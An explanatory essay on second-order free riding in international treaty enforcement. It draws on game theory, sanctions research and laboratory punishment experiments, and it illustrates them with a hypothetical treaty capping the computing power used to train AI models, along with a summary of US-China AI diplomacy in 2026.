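# Second-order free riding: why states leave the punishment of treaty violators to others, and what would make joint punishment of an AI-treaty violator credible

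## What second-order free riding is

Second-order free riding means wanting a rule-breaker punished while leaving the burden of punishment to somebody else. The idea comes from the study of collective action, that is, of when people or governments with a shared interest will act on it. It matters for treaties because most have no police. If a state breaks one, the other parties have to punish it themselves, and each would rather that another did it.

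Suppose a group of states has agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model, and inspectors catch one party running a training job far above the cap. Nobody disputes the finding. Every other party condemns the breach and wants it stopped. But stopping it means cutting off chip sales, freezing assets or closing a market, and a government that does any of this loses trade, angers its own exporters and invites retaliation. So each government waits for another to go first, and the training run finishes without anyone enforcing the cap, even though every other party supported it.

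### Restraint and punishment as public goods

In economics, a public good is something that its supplier cannot prevent anyone from benefiting from, and that one party can enjoy without leaving less for others. A lighthouse is the textbook example. Restraint in AI development would be a public good to the extent that the dangers cross borders. If nobody builds an uncontrollable system, a state that never held back is as safe as the states that did.

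Free riding is taking such a benefit without contributing to it. The violator in the story above is a first-order free rider because it benefits from the other parties' restraint without restraining itself.

The usual model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In an example with invented payoffs, two states can each restrain their AI programs or race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If one races while the other restrains, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both race and get 1 each. It is debatable whether AI development fits this model. A government convinced that the first dangerously capable system would escape its makers would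 not want to race alone, so its payoff for doing so should be a large negative number instead of 4. A treaty needs penalties for governments that are not convinced of this.

A penalty of 2 points for racing makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival shows restraint, racing now yields 2 points and restraint yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields −1 and restraint yields 0. In theory the penalty solves the problem, provided that somebody imposes it.

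The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group will not supply itself with a public good merely because all its members would gain. It needs coercion, or some other reward or penalty that applies to each member according to whether they contributed. Olson called these selective incentives. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980), pointed out that providing selective incentives also takes resources. Everyone who wants the public good gains when somebody else provides them, so providing them is itself a collective action problem.

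Oliver also noticed that rewards must be provided each time someone cooperates, while punishments must be carried out only when someone does not. A threat that works therefore requires almost nothing from whoever makes it. This makes it easy for governments to endorse penalties when they sign a treaty, since they expect never to apply them and will bear the burden of punishing only if the threat fails. A threat is credible if the state that made it would still find it worthwhile to carry out after a violation. Many threats that seem sound when a treaty is signed do not meet this condition.

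The social theorist Jon Elster explained the problem clearly in *The Cement of Society* (1989), using trade unions as the example. Suppose workers keep a union together by ostracizing colleagues who refuse to join. A self-interested worker has little reason to take part, because shunning a colleague is unpleasant for the person who does it, while the whole membership shares the benefit of a stronger union. Elster concluded that punishment is itself a public good. Punishing the workers who fail to punish doesn't straightforwardly solve the problem, because somebody would have to do that too, and each worker would again have reason to leave it to others.

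The same argument applies to states as to workers. A state that accepts a loss to punish a violator is an enforcer. A state that wants the violator punished but does not help is an abstainer, and abstainers are the second-order free riders. If the enforcers succeed, the abstainers are just as safe and have kept their trade. An abstainer may also have complied fully with the training cap. Unless the treaty obliged it to punish, it has broken no promise, which makes abstention much harder to condemn than the original violation.

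The two layers are connected because a government thinking of exceeding the cap can work out the other parties' incentives as well as they can. If it expects them all to wait for one another to punish, it will disregard the penalty and face the original dilemma again, where racing is in its interest.

### The ten-state example

In a simple example of this incentive, ten states, not counting the violator, want a violation stopped. Stopping it is worth 10 to each of them and costs 28 in total, however they share the cost.

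Together the ten states would gain 100 at a cost of 28, so punishment is worth it for the group. But a state that punishes alone pays the whole 28 for a benefit of 10 and loses 18. If all ten share the cost equally, each pays 2.8 and nets 7.2. If one abstains and the other nine go ahead, the nine pay 3.11 each and net 6.89, while the abstainer keeps the full 10.

| States that punish | Cost to each enforcer | Net result for each enforcer | Net result for each abstainer |
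|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | −18 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | −4 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.33 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 9 | 3.11 | 6.89 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 | none |

The tenth state saves 2.8 by leaving. Its departure costs the other nine the same amount in total, but that is only about 0.31 each, which is hardly worth a diplomatic dispute. Each of the ten can reason the same way. Abstaining leaves a state better off whatever the others do: it gets 0 instead of −18 if nobody else acts, 10 instead of 0.67 if two others act, and 10 instead of 7.2 if all nine others act. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. If they all abstain, each gets 0, whereas each would get 7.2 if they all acted.

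The argument for free riding depends heavily on holding the other states' choices fixed. If a state believes that its own exit would make the remaining nine give up, it compares 7.2 from staying with 0 from leaving, and it stays. A government's choice therefore depends largely on whether it thinks the joint effort would collapse without it. Models of cartels, which face the same difficulty, cover that case.

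The example also treats all ten states as alike. Real stakes differ, and a state that valued stopping the violator at more than 28 would pay the full cost alone if it had to (Olson called a group with such a member "privileged"). The total cost would also probably depend on who took part. When ten states close their markets together, the violator has fewer other places to buy and sell, so a joint effort may cost less in total than one state acting alone, or may work where one state would fail.

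### Four other reasons why a violation goes unpunished

Governments may issue statements of concern about a violation and then do nothing for any of several reasons, so an unpunished violation is not in itself evidence of free riding. These reasons look much the same from outside, but an analyst can tell them apart by asking what would have to change before a given state acted.

A state may decline to join a punishment simply because it doubts the facts. An outside observer can see that a data center is drawing a lot of power without knowing what its chips are computing, so a government may honestly be unsure whether anyone crossed the cap. In the ten-state example, a state that puts the chance of a real violation at one in five values action at 2 rather than 10, and it would refuse to pay 2.8 even if its own share decided the outcome. It needs to be at least 28 percent sure before an equal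 share is worth paying, and surer still if punishing an innocent state would do harm. Better evidence can persuade this state to join, but it won't change the decision of an abstainer, which already has the evidence.

States that are willing to punish can also fail to coordinate. Suppose the sanctions in the example work only if all ten states join, because any holdout could replace whatever the others stopped supplying. If the other nine join, a state gets 7.2 by joining and 0 by abstaining, so it gains nothing by staying out. But a state that imposes sanctions while another hesitates harms itself and achieves nothing, and fear of this can stop all ten from acting. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. A common start date and a public list of commitments might be enough to resolve it, because a state that was only waiting for reassurance will join once it learns that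 the other nine have firmly committed. The same list would not help with the original problem, and could make it worse by reassuring an abstainer that the others will act without it.

Some states leave punishment to others because they lack the means to punish. A country that makes no chips, buys little from the violator and holds none of its assets has little to withhold, though it might pay into a common fund if one existed. Lack of means rarely explains inaction fully, because nearly every state can do something, even if it can only refuse to let shipments pass through its ports, and a government can exaggerate its weakness.

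Finally, a state may oppose the rule, or at least oppose enforcing it against this violator. It may have signed under pressure or changed governments since, or the violator may be an ally. If stopping the violation is worth only 2 to it, splitting the cost equally among ten states will not persuade it to join. If punishment cost nothing, an abstainer would vote for it, while an opponent would still vote against it or not care.

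These tests are hard to apply to real governments because a state that abstains from punishment has good reason to disguise its motive. Asking for another round of inspections takes little effort and sounds responsible, and no foreign minister is likely to announce a plan to leave the punishment to others. What a state does after the evidence comes in, or after others have committed, is a better guide to its motive than the reason it gives. One government can also have several motives at once. Still, the distinction matters to treaty drafters, because more inspectors will not stop free riding and a cost-sharing formula will not win over a state that dislikes the rule.

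### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

The training cap in these examples is hypothetical, and binding limits on the most advanced AI systems exist only in drafts that researchers have written. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com staff, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and in mid-November public statements still left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI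 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). President Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that both favored "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government appears to have published a separate result from the November dialogue, and the leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

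Enforcement is absent today because there is no limit to enforce, not because states are free riding on punishment. At least on the American side, the main reason no limit exists looks like real opposition. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence, the administration's word for AI, "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to remarks reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed dialogue but ruled out any drift toward global governance. Other governments want more. In the same week as the summit, a group of 22 states led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that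 campaigns for limits on AI. Signing a declaration requires very little of a government, so the list of signatories gives almost no indication of which states would give up trade to defend a binding limit if one existed.

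## When a single state chooses to punish

In the ten-state example, no state punishes alone, because it would lose 28 by stopping the violator and gain only 10. A state with a huge market, or one that makes parts the violator can't buy elsewhere, might be able to stop the violator at a much smaller loss. It would still have to consider how other governments would react. In *The rational enforcement of international law* (2009), the political scientist Alexander Thompson models such a state's decision as a small game. He calls second-order free riding among states the sanctioners' dilemma.

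### Three states and their payoffs

A potential violator first chooses whether to keep or break the treaty. If it breaks the treaty, a powerful state that wants the rule upheld can impose sanctions or ignore the violation. If that state imposes sanctions, a third state, representing the rest of the world, supports or opposes them. All three know one another's payoffs.

The violator is tempted to break the treaty because complying is a burden. An unpunished violation harms the powerful state by *v* and also harms the third state. Sanctions cost the powerful state *m* in lost trade or military expense. If the third state opposes the sanctions, the powerful state suffers a further political loss, *p*, because governments that suspect it of pursuing its own ends may stop cooperating with it elsewhere or trust it less afterwards.

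The third state risks a loss whether it supports or opposes the sanctions. If it supports them, it loses *u*, because its own voters or other governments may condemn it for backing an action they consider unilateral or unlawful. This loss grows when the rule is vague or the facts are in dispute. If it opposes them, it loses *z*, the trade, aid or military help that the powerful state can take away.

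| Outcome | Violator | Powerful state | Third state | Powerful state's result if *v* = 10, *m* = 6, *p* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | minus the cost of complying | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violation, no sanctions | 0 | −*v* | minus its own harm | −10 |
| Sanctions with support | minus the cost of sanctions | −*m* | −*u* | −6 |
| Sanctions with opposition | minus the cost of sanctions | −*m* − *p* | −*z* | −13 |

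Solving a game like this means working backward from the last move. The third state supports sanctions if *u* is smaller than *z*. Knowing this, the powerful state never imposes them if *v* is below *m*, and always does if *v* is above *m* + *p*. In between, it imposes them only if it expects support. The violator can foresee this, so it complies if it expects sanctions that would hurt it more than complying would.

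The numbers in the last column fall in the middle range. The powerful state loses 10 if it stands aside, 6 if it punishes with support, and 13 if it punishes against opposition. It therefore punishes when it has support and does not punish when it faces opposition.

The enforcer may be able to buy the support it lacks. Suppose the third state loses 5 by backing the sanctions (*u*) and 2 by opposing them (*z*). It will switch sides for any payment above 3. Added to the 6 the enforcer loses by imposing sanctions, this brings its total loss to a little over 9, still less than the 10 it loses by doing nothing. Thompson's condition for such a deal is that *p* exceeds *u* − *z*, but this is enough only for a state that would impose sanctions in any case. The enforcer here would otherwise do nothing, so the most it can pay without ending up worse off is 4 (10 minus 6). If *u* were 7, the third state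 would want at least 5. The deal would still meet Thompson's condition, since *p* is 7, but the enforcer would lose at least 11 and do better by ignoring the violation.

Thompson describes the deal as a promise not to penalize the third state if it cooperates, which amounts to a threat. If the threat works, it costs the enforcer less than paying the third state would. But if the third state still refuses, carrying out the threat would damage the enforcer's relations with a bystander while it is already in conflict with the violator, so it may well decide not to.

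Two simplifications make punishment look easier in this game than it probably is. Only one state can impose sanctions, so it can't leave the job to others. The payoffs also imply that sanctions always end the harm, because the enforcer loses only *m*. If sanctions worked only half the time, they would be worth 5 to the enforcer in the example, and it would not give up 6 to impose them even if every other state supported it. It would need to be at least 60 percent confident that they would work.

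### Guzman's pessimism and Thompson's reply

Thompson was replying to the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who tried in *How International Law Works* (2008) to explain why purely self-interested states obey the law. Guzman gave three reasons: other states might stop complying in return, retaliate, or stop trusting the violator. He thought the threat to stop complying would do little where a treaty protects a public good. (A state that answered an illegal training run with one of its own would add to the danger the cap was meant to prevent.) He also thought that threats to retaliate would often not be credible, and that free riding would weaken them further in a treaty with many parties.

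That left reputation, which needs no volunteer because states can think less of a violator without giving anything up. Even so, Guzman described reputation as only "putting a thumb on the scale", and expected it to matter least when security is at stake or when the violator has little reputation to lose. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster, in *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), doubted that it could do even that much to protect public goods. A bad reputation hurts a state mainly if others then shut it out of agreements, and shutting it out is self-defeating when a problem needs everyone's participation. Brewster did not expect the members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to bar a state that missed its emissions target from later environmental agreements, because its absence would do the environment more harm. Expelling a violator from an AI treaty would similarly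 release it from the cap.

Thompson accepted that retaliation is a collective action problem but thought Guzman had overlooked much of what an enforcer could gain, including the survival of the treaty. If unpunished violations lead to more violations, a state deciding whether to punish should count the later ones as well as the present one. In repeated play, this can sustain what economists call community enforcement. In the ten-state example, suppose that one unpunished violation would lead to two similar ones. Each state's stake then rises from 10 to 30 (ignoring any discount for later harm), which is more than the 28 it would lose by punishing. Any of the ten would now act if it were sure that nobody else would, but because the treaty's survival is also a public good, each would still prefer to let another do it.

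Abstainers, however, get no share of the reputation an enforcer earns, which makes it a selective incentive in Olson's sense. The enforcer that loses 13 by acting and 10 by not acting would act if its private gain exceeded 3. Thompson thought that punishing a violator could earn a state two reputations at once, as a defender of the law and as a tough opponent. But an enforcer most needs this reputational gain when other states oppose it, and those states are unlikely to see it as a defender of the law, though it may still look tough.

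Brewster's other doubts concern states deciding whether to comply, but they apply equally to enforcers. A government with two years left in office bears the burden of sanctions immediately, while its successors get much of the reputational gain. Other states may infer little about a government's toughness over AI from its toughness over trade. Brewster also complained that reputation can be used to explain any outcome after the fact. When the United States broke trade rules by raising steel tariffs in 2002, Guzman's theory was compatible with either a large loss of reputation or hardly any. Thompson's version has the same weakness, because it offers no way to measure the enforcer's gain before the enforcer acts.

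Thompson added that voters and industries harmed by a violation may press their government to punish it. This seems right, but such pressure probably helps least when punishment is expensive. Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, cites research showing that American presidents gain support at home when they impose sanctions, and survey experiments in which public support for sanctions was highest when people expected them to cost little.

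The rest of Thompson's reply is about lowering *p*. An international organization can clarify an ambiguous rule and establish what the violator did. Going through one also provides evidence of the enforcer's motives, since a state that only wanted to bully a rival would be unlikely to accept the delay and scrutiny. All three make support safer for the third state.

Mertens tested a related claim using sanctions from 1945 to 2005, checking whether the target retaliated with its own sanctions within a year. For states with economies more than a hundred times the size of the target's, the estimated chance of retaliation was about 1 percent with or without an organization's backing. For states with economies less than a third the size of the target's, it was 12.2 percent without backing and 1.7 percent with it. In 2015, for instance, the World Trade Organization authorized Canada and Mexico to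 impose over $1 billion in sanctions on the United States in a dispute over food labels. The American economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined, but the United States did not retaliate.

These results fit Thompson's argument only loosely. Mertens measured retaliation by the target, not opposition from third states, so *p* itself remains untested. Organizations may also prefer to back sanctions that were unlikely to provoke retaliation anyway, although the pattern for weaker states held in statistical models meant to account for this. And the weaker states benefited, whereas Thompson had a powerful enforcer in mind. This may be good news for an AI treaty, because if the United States or China violated it, nearly every possible enforcer would be the weaker side. But backing is hard to get. States have to negotiate for it, often softening their demands and losing time, and organizations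 were involved in only about a quarter of the cases.

Thompson warned against judging enforcement by the sanctions states impose, since these are the cases where deterrence failed. That is fair, but an absence of sanctions isn't evidence that the threat of punishment works either. States may have kept to a treaty because they feared punishment, or because they never wanted to break it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

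Some acts of enforcement are easy enough for almost any state to perform alone. A state has to file a complaint to start a treaty's procedures, and one complaint is enough. Diekmann (1985) analyzed this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of *n* players gains *b* if at least one of them volunteers, and anyone who volunteers loses *c*, which is less than *b*. In the original ten-state example, a state does better by abstaining whatever the others do, but here it would rather file the complaint itself than have nobody file.

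If the states are alike and decide at the same moment without consulting one another, the natural solution is for each to file with some probability. That probability has to leave every state indifferent between filing and waiting, because otherwise all of them would file or none would. Call each state's chance of not filing *q*. A state that files gets *b* − *c* for certain. A state that waits gets *b* unless all the *n* − 1 others wait too, so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). The two are equal when

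*q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, or *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The chance that all *n* states wait is *q*^*n*, which comes to (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

Suppose a complaint is worth 10 to each state and costs 2.5 to file, so that *c*/*b* is 0.25. With two states, each files with a probability of 75 percent, and the chance that nobody files is 6 percent. With ten states, each files with a probability of only 14 percent, and the chance that nobody files rises to 21 percent. That chance approaches 25 percent as the group grows. The chance that nobody acts is much higher when the cost of punishing is close to the benefit. For ten states with 30 at stake and a cost of 28 that they cannot share, the formula gives 93 percent.

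The game also has solutions in which one particular state always files and the others never do. Governments could agree whose turn it is, or a treaty could settle the matter in advance. Costs may also fall when several states act together. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, showed that larger groups can then be more likely to succeed. In their model, if a lone complainant's cost is a quarter of the benefit and each additional complainant cuts everybody's cost to a quarter of what it was, the chance that none of ten states acts drops from 21 percent to about 0.6 percent. That discount is very steep, and if volunteers merely split a fixed cost equally, larger groups still fail more often.

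People in laboratories volunteer more than the formula predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people play the game once, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of 5 or 8. All twelve groups of 15 had at least one volunteer, as did the four larger groups, although in theory about half of the groups of 15 should have failed at the lower cost and nearly four-fifths at the higher. Groups of three did worse, with a volunteer in 67 percent of them at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher. Kopányi-Peuker also describes an experiment in which groups of three had two minutes for someone to volunteer. About 84 percent succeeded, but in two-thirds of those cases the volunteer waited until the last moments. A similar delay could defeat a training cap if the training run finished before anyone complained.

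The record of real complaints is less encouraging. States have been able to file complaints against one another under United Nations human rights treaties for decades, but no state did so until 2018, according to BIICL's *Inter-State Complaints in International Human Rights Law*, an event report from a British legal research institute. Two of the three complaints that year came from Qatar, against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had cut ties with it the year before. Qatar was therefore an injured party, not a bystander acting for others. The decades without a complaint are hard to reconcile with a burden one quarter the size of the benefit. More likely, filing takes little paperwork but badly strains diplomatic relations, or most governments see little benefit in it.

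Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first two decades. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. Free riding cannot explain why it didn't, because its members spent far more on the airstrikes than a request would have cost.

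### States that oppose the punishment

Everyone in Diekmann's game wants somebody to volunteer. Schneider and Slantchev, in *Abiding by the Vote* (2013), objected that in most international disputes some states oppose the collective action and will spend resources to stop it. Supporters then have to overcome both this opposition and free riding in their own ranks.

Their example is the dispute over genetically modified crops. European restrictions cut American corn exports to the European Union from $211 million in 1997 to $0.5 million in 2005. The United States brought a trade complaint and threatened to cut off aid to African countries that kept similar restrictions. Egypt at first supported the complaint, and when it withdrew, the United States pulled out of free trade talks with it. The European Union spent money to offset the possible loss of American aid in Africa and tied trade benefits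 to its own approach. In Thompson's terms, Egypt was the third state and the trade talks were *z*. But in Thompson's game only the enforcer can bid for the third state's support, and here both sides were bidding. In the earlier example, the third state would switch for a little over 3 and the enforcer could offer up to 4. If an opponent offered the third state 2 to stay put, the enforcer would need to offer a little over 5, which is more than it could.

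Thompson also disagrees with Schneider and Slantchev about what opposition does. In Thompson's game it embarrasses the enforcer but doesn't weaken the sanctions, and Thompson cites research that found no straightforward link between how many states take part and how well sanctions work. Schneider and Slantchev assume that opposition cancels support one for one, so an action succeeds only if its supporters outspend its opponents by the action's full cost. Which assumption fits probably depends on the punishment. An outside state can do little about assets frozen in a foreign bank, but it can resell chips to a state under embargo. If two of the ten states in the running example spent 12 on resupplying the violator, stopping the violator would cost the others 40 instead of 28, and at least five of them, instead of three, would have to join before each came out ahead.

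States can also free ride by pretending to oppose a joint action. In a coalition of the willing, only the states that vote for an action contribute to it, so a supporter can vote no, let the others contribute and still enjoy the result. The others cannot punish it for this because they cannot tell it from a sincere opponent. If every member must contribute regardless of its vote, a supporter cannot avoid contributing by lying, but opponents must contribute to an action they dislike. They will do so only if they value future cooperation highly. In an example with 20 members, each 75 percent likely to support a given action, the members could sustain either arrangement only if they discounted the next round's benefits by no more than about 20 percent.

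In Schneider and Slantchev's alternative, members pay a neutral agent before they know which case will come up or which side they will be on. The agent acts if enough members vote yes, and it holds enough money to overcome any remaining opposition. This arrangement requires no threats or patience, but it costs more and relies on members not knowing where they will stand. That uncertainty would be difficult to preserve under a cap on AI training, because only a few states could train a model large enough to break the cap, and their allies already know who they are.

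## What experiments show about people who leave punishment to others

If the ten states in the running example cared only about their own payoffs, none would punish the violator. In laboratory experiments, students face much the same choice with small sums of money, and many punish anyway. Many others leave the punishing to them and earn more as a result.

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some tokens, decides how many to put into a common project, and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the total in the project and divides it equally among the members. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each member earns more by giving nothing. In versions with punishment, members then see what the others gave and can pay to reduce another member's earnings.

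### Punishing at one's own expense

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students in Zurich play in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed to a shared project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. The students played ten rounds with the option to punish each other and ten without it. Some groups stayed together, while others changed members every round. Everyone knew when the game would end, and nobody could build a reputation, because the screen listed the other members in random order. The option to punish more than doubled average contributions in both kinds of group. It should have changed nothing if players cared only about money, because such players would never pay to punish under these conditions.

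| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students mostly punished members who gave less than the rest, and punished them harder the further they fell short. In stable groups, 89 percent of the penalties for giving less than the full 20 tokens led to a larger contribution in the next round. Punishment lowered the groups' earnings at first, but by the last round stable groups earned about 20 percent more than they did without it.

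Punishment was also cheap. Suppose three members give all their tokens and the fourth gives none. The fourth earns 44 tokens (the 20 it kept plus 0.4 times 60), which is 12 more than it would earn by contributing fully, while each of the others earns 24 instead of 32. Each penalty point takes away 10 percent of the target's earnings, and one student could assign three points for 4 tokens, enough to wipe out the gain from free riding. A student acting alone would therefore pay 4 tokens to stop a loss of 8 per round, whereas a state acting alone in the ten-state example pays 28 to stop a loss of 10.

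A student in a stable group might therefore have expected to recover the money spent on punishing within a round or two. That expectation can't fully explain the punishment, because students also punished in groups that changed every round, where strangers would benefit from any improvement in the target's behavior.

People who contribute nothing themselves do not necessarily leave punishment to those who contribute. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, tested this with 184 students in Nottingham and then with another 272. They first asked each student how much to give for every possible average contribution by the others. About a quarter, the free riders, would give nothing whatever the others did, and about half, the cooperators, would give more as the others gave more. The students then played a single round, most of them with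 the option to punish. In the first study, among students who met someone less generous than themselves, 57 percent of the free riders and 44 percent of the cooperators paid to punish. Only 46 students were in that position, so the difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign that free riders held back. The free riders also reported about as much anger as the cooperators did.

Most of these free riders had contributed to avoid being punished themselves before they punished anyone else. A government that joined a training cap reluctantly might likewise resent a cheat as much as an enthusiastic member would. But both types of student punished less often when punishment took less from the target. When a token spent on punishment took three from the target, 71 percent of free riders and 60 percent of cooperators punished, compared with 39 and 29 percent when it took only one.

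### Players who let others punish

In larger groups that played for longer, punishers were a small minority. In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015), 238 students in Vienna played 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. Each round, the students chose among several games with different rules. In one game, a student could give 1 unit of money, which the experimenters tripled and divided among the other players. Those who gave could then pay half a unit per free rider to take 1 unit from each.

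In nine of the groups, only 9 percent of the decisions in this game were to punish. Second-order free riders, the students who contributed but left punishment to others, earned 4.77 units a round on average, against 3.78 for those who punished. The few punishers still held ordinary free riding to 16 percent. In the other nine groups, where 12 percent of decisions were to punish, second-order free riders also earned more than punishers.

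The players in these games were victims of the free riding they punished. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, studied bystanders, who are closer to states that a violation has not directly injured. Two people played a prisoner's dilemma while one or more others watched and could pay to punish them. In the United Kingdom, each bystander punished a cheat less often and less severely when other bystanders were present, but the reduction was small enough that several bystanders still imposed more punishment in total than one did. In India, bystanders punished less overall, and the presence of others made no discernible difference. So some people do leave punishment to others, but adding bystanders need not reduce the total, although it often does in the volunteer's dilemma.

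### Retaliation against punishers

In the Zurich experiment, players could not be sure who had punished them and could not take revenge on that person directly. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players punish those who had punished them. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. The groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish.

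Governments decide through discussion among many people, which might restrain revenge. *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) compared 96 students who played alone with 240 who played in teams of three. Each team chatted for a minute before every decision. Spending 1 point on punishment took 3 from the target, who could then retaliate at the same rate. The option to punish did not raise contributions by a statistically significant amount in either format. Players who had punished a low contributor lost an average of 1.9 points to retaliation, and those who had punished a generous one lost 2.6, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The chat logs showed that emotion drove both punishment and revenge.

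Three students with a minute to talk are a poor model of a cabinet that can deliberate for weeks. More time might reduce the anger behind retaliation, but it would probably also reduce the anger that makes people punish.

Even when nobody retaliates directly, punishment can cost a group more than it gains from higher contributions. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, producing 360 versions. Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players could give. But earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In a second wave of experiments, the drop was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and on the edge of statistical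 significance. The effect also varied widely in that wave, where punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one version of the game and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another.

Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. The damage a punisher could do per coin spent had almost no predictive value. In the Nottingham study, people bought less punishment when it did less damage, but the larger study measured whether groups ended up richer or poorer, and the damage per coin did not reliably affect that.

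The result on communication is mildly encouraging for treaties, because governments can talk as much as they like. But Abdullah Almaatouq, who co-wrote the study, advised against basing policy directly on it. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), he warned of a "large gap" between these games and real settings.

### Punishing those who do not punish

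If abstainers earn more than enforcers, one possible response is to punish the abstainers too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Each of 20 players had a level of boldness (readiness to cheat) and of vengefulness (readiness to punish cheaters). Cheating gained a player 3 points and took 1 from everyone else. A player who saw the cheating could give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheater. The traits of players who scored well became more common in the next generation.

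Vengefulness tended to die out because punishing lowered the punisher's own payoff, and cheating then increased. Axelrod next let players punish anyone they saw failing to punish a cheat, with the same losses for punisher and punished, and called this a metanorm. Cheating almost disappeared in all five runs of 100 generations.

The result was fragile. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and could get the opposite outcome by running it for much longer, slightly changing some of its parameters, or altering how successful traits spread. Zhang and colleagues point out a weakness in any scheme that relies on individuals to punish. While nobody cheats, a player who would never punish looks exactly like one who would, so other players cannot penalize that unwillingness until there is a violation, when it may be too late.

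Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a more favorable result mathematically in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). Their moralistic players punish cheats, people who fail to punish cheats, and people who fail to punish those people. Once such players are common, nobody gains by breaking the rule. But as the title's "or Anything Else" indicates, the same mechanism can preserve any behavior, including one that harms the whole group. The model also does little to explain how the first few enforcers survive.

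In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd model a group in which members lose nothing by punishing. Members first have the chance to contribute to a common project, and afterwards they have repeated chances to help one another. They refuse help to anyone who did not contribute. Refusing spares them the resources that helping would take, so nobody has a reason to leave it to others. A donor similarly saves money by cutting off aid to a treaty violator, but a company that refuses to sell the violator chips gives up a profit.

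Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether people will punish those who leave punishment to others. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) reports that people usually punish free riders but refuse to punish those who cooperate without punishing. In the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, however, British bystanders who could punish one another imposed heavy penalties on those who had let a cheat go. The prospect of these penalties made bystanders punish cheats more, so cheating a cooperative partner was no longer profitable. Indian bystanders also punished peers who had let a cheat go, but cheating remained profitable there. The experiment had a single anonymous round, with no risk of later revenge, so it probably shows people at their most willing to punish bystanders who let cheats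 go.

### Paying into a fund beforehand

A group can also collect money for punishment before anyone cheats. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested this in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), with 48 groups of four. Members could give to a common project and, in some groups, to a fund used to fine whoever had given least to the project. People who trusted others less gave less to the project when there was no fund, but more to the fund when there was one. Rivals negotiating over AI also have little trust in one another, so they may be readier to pay for enforcement.

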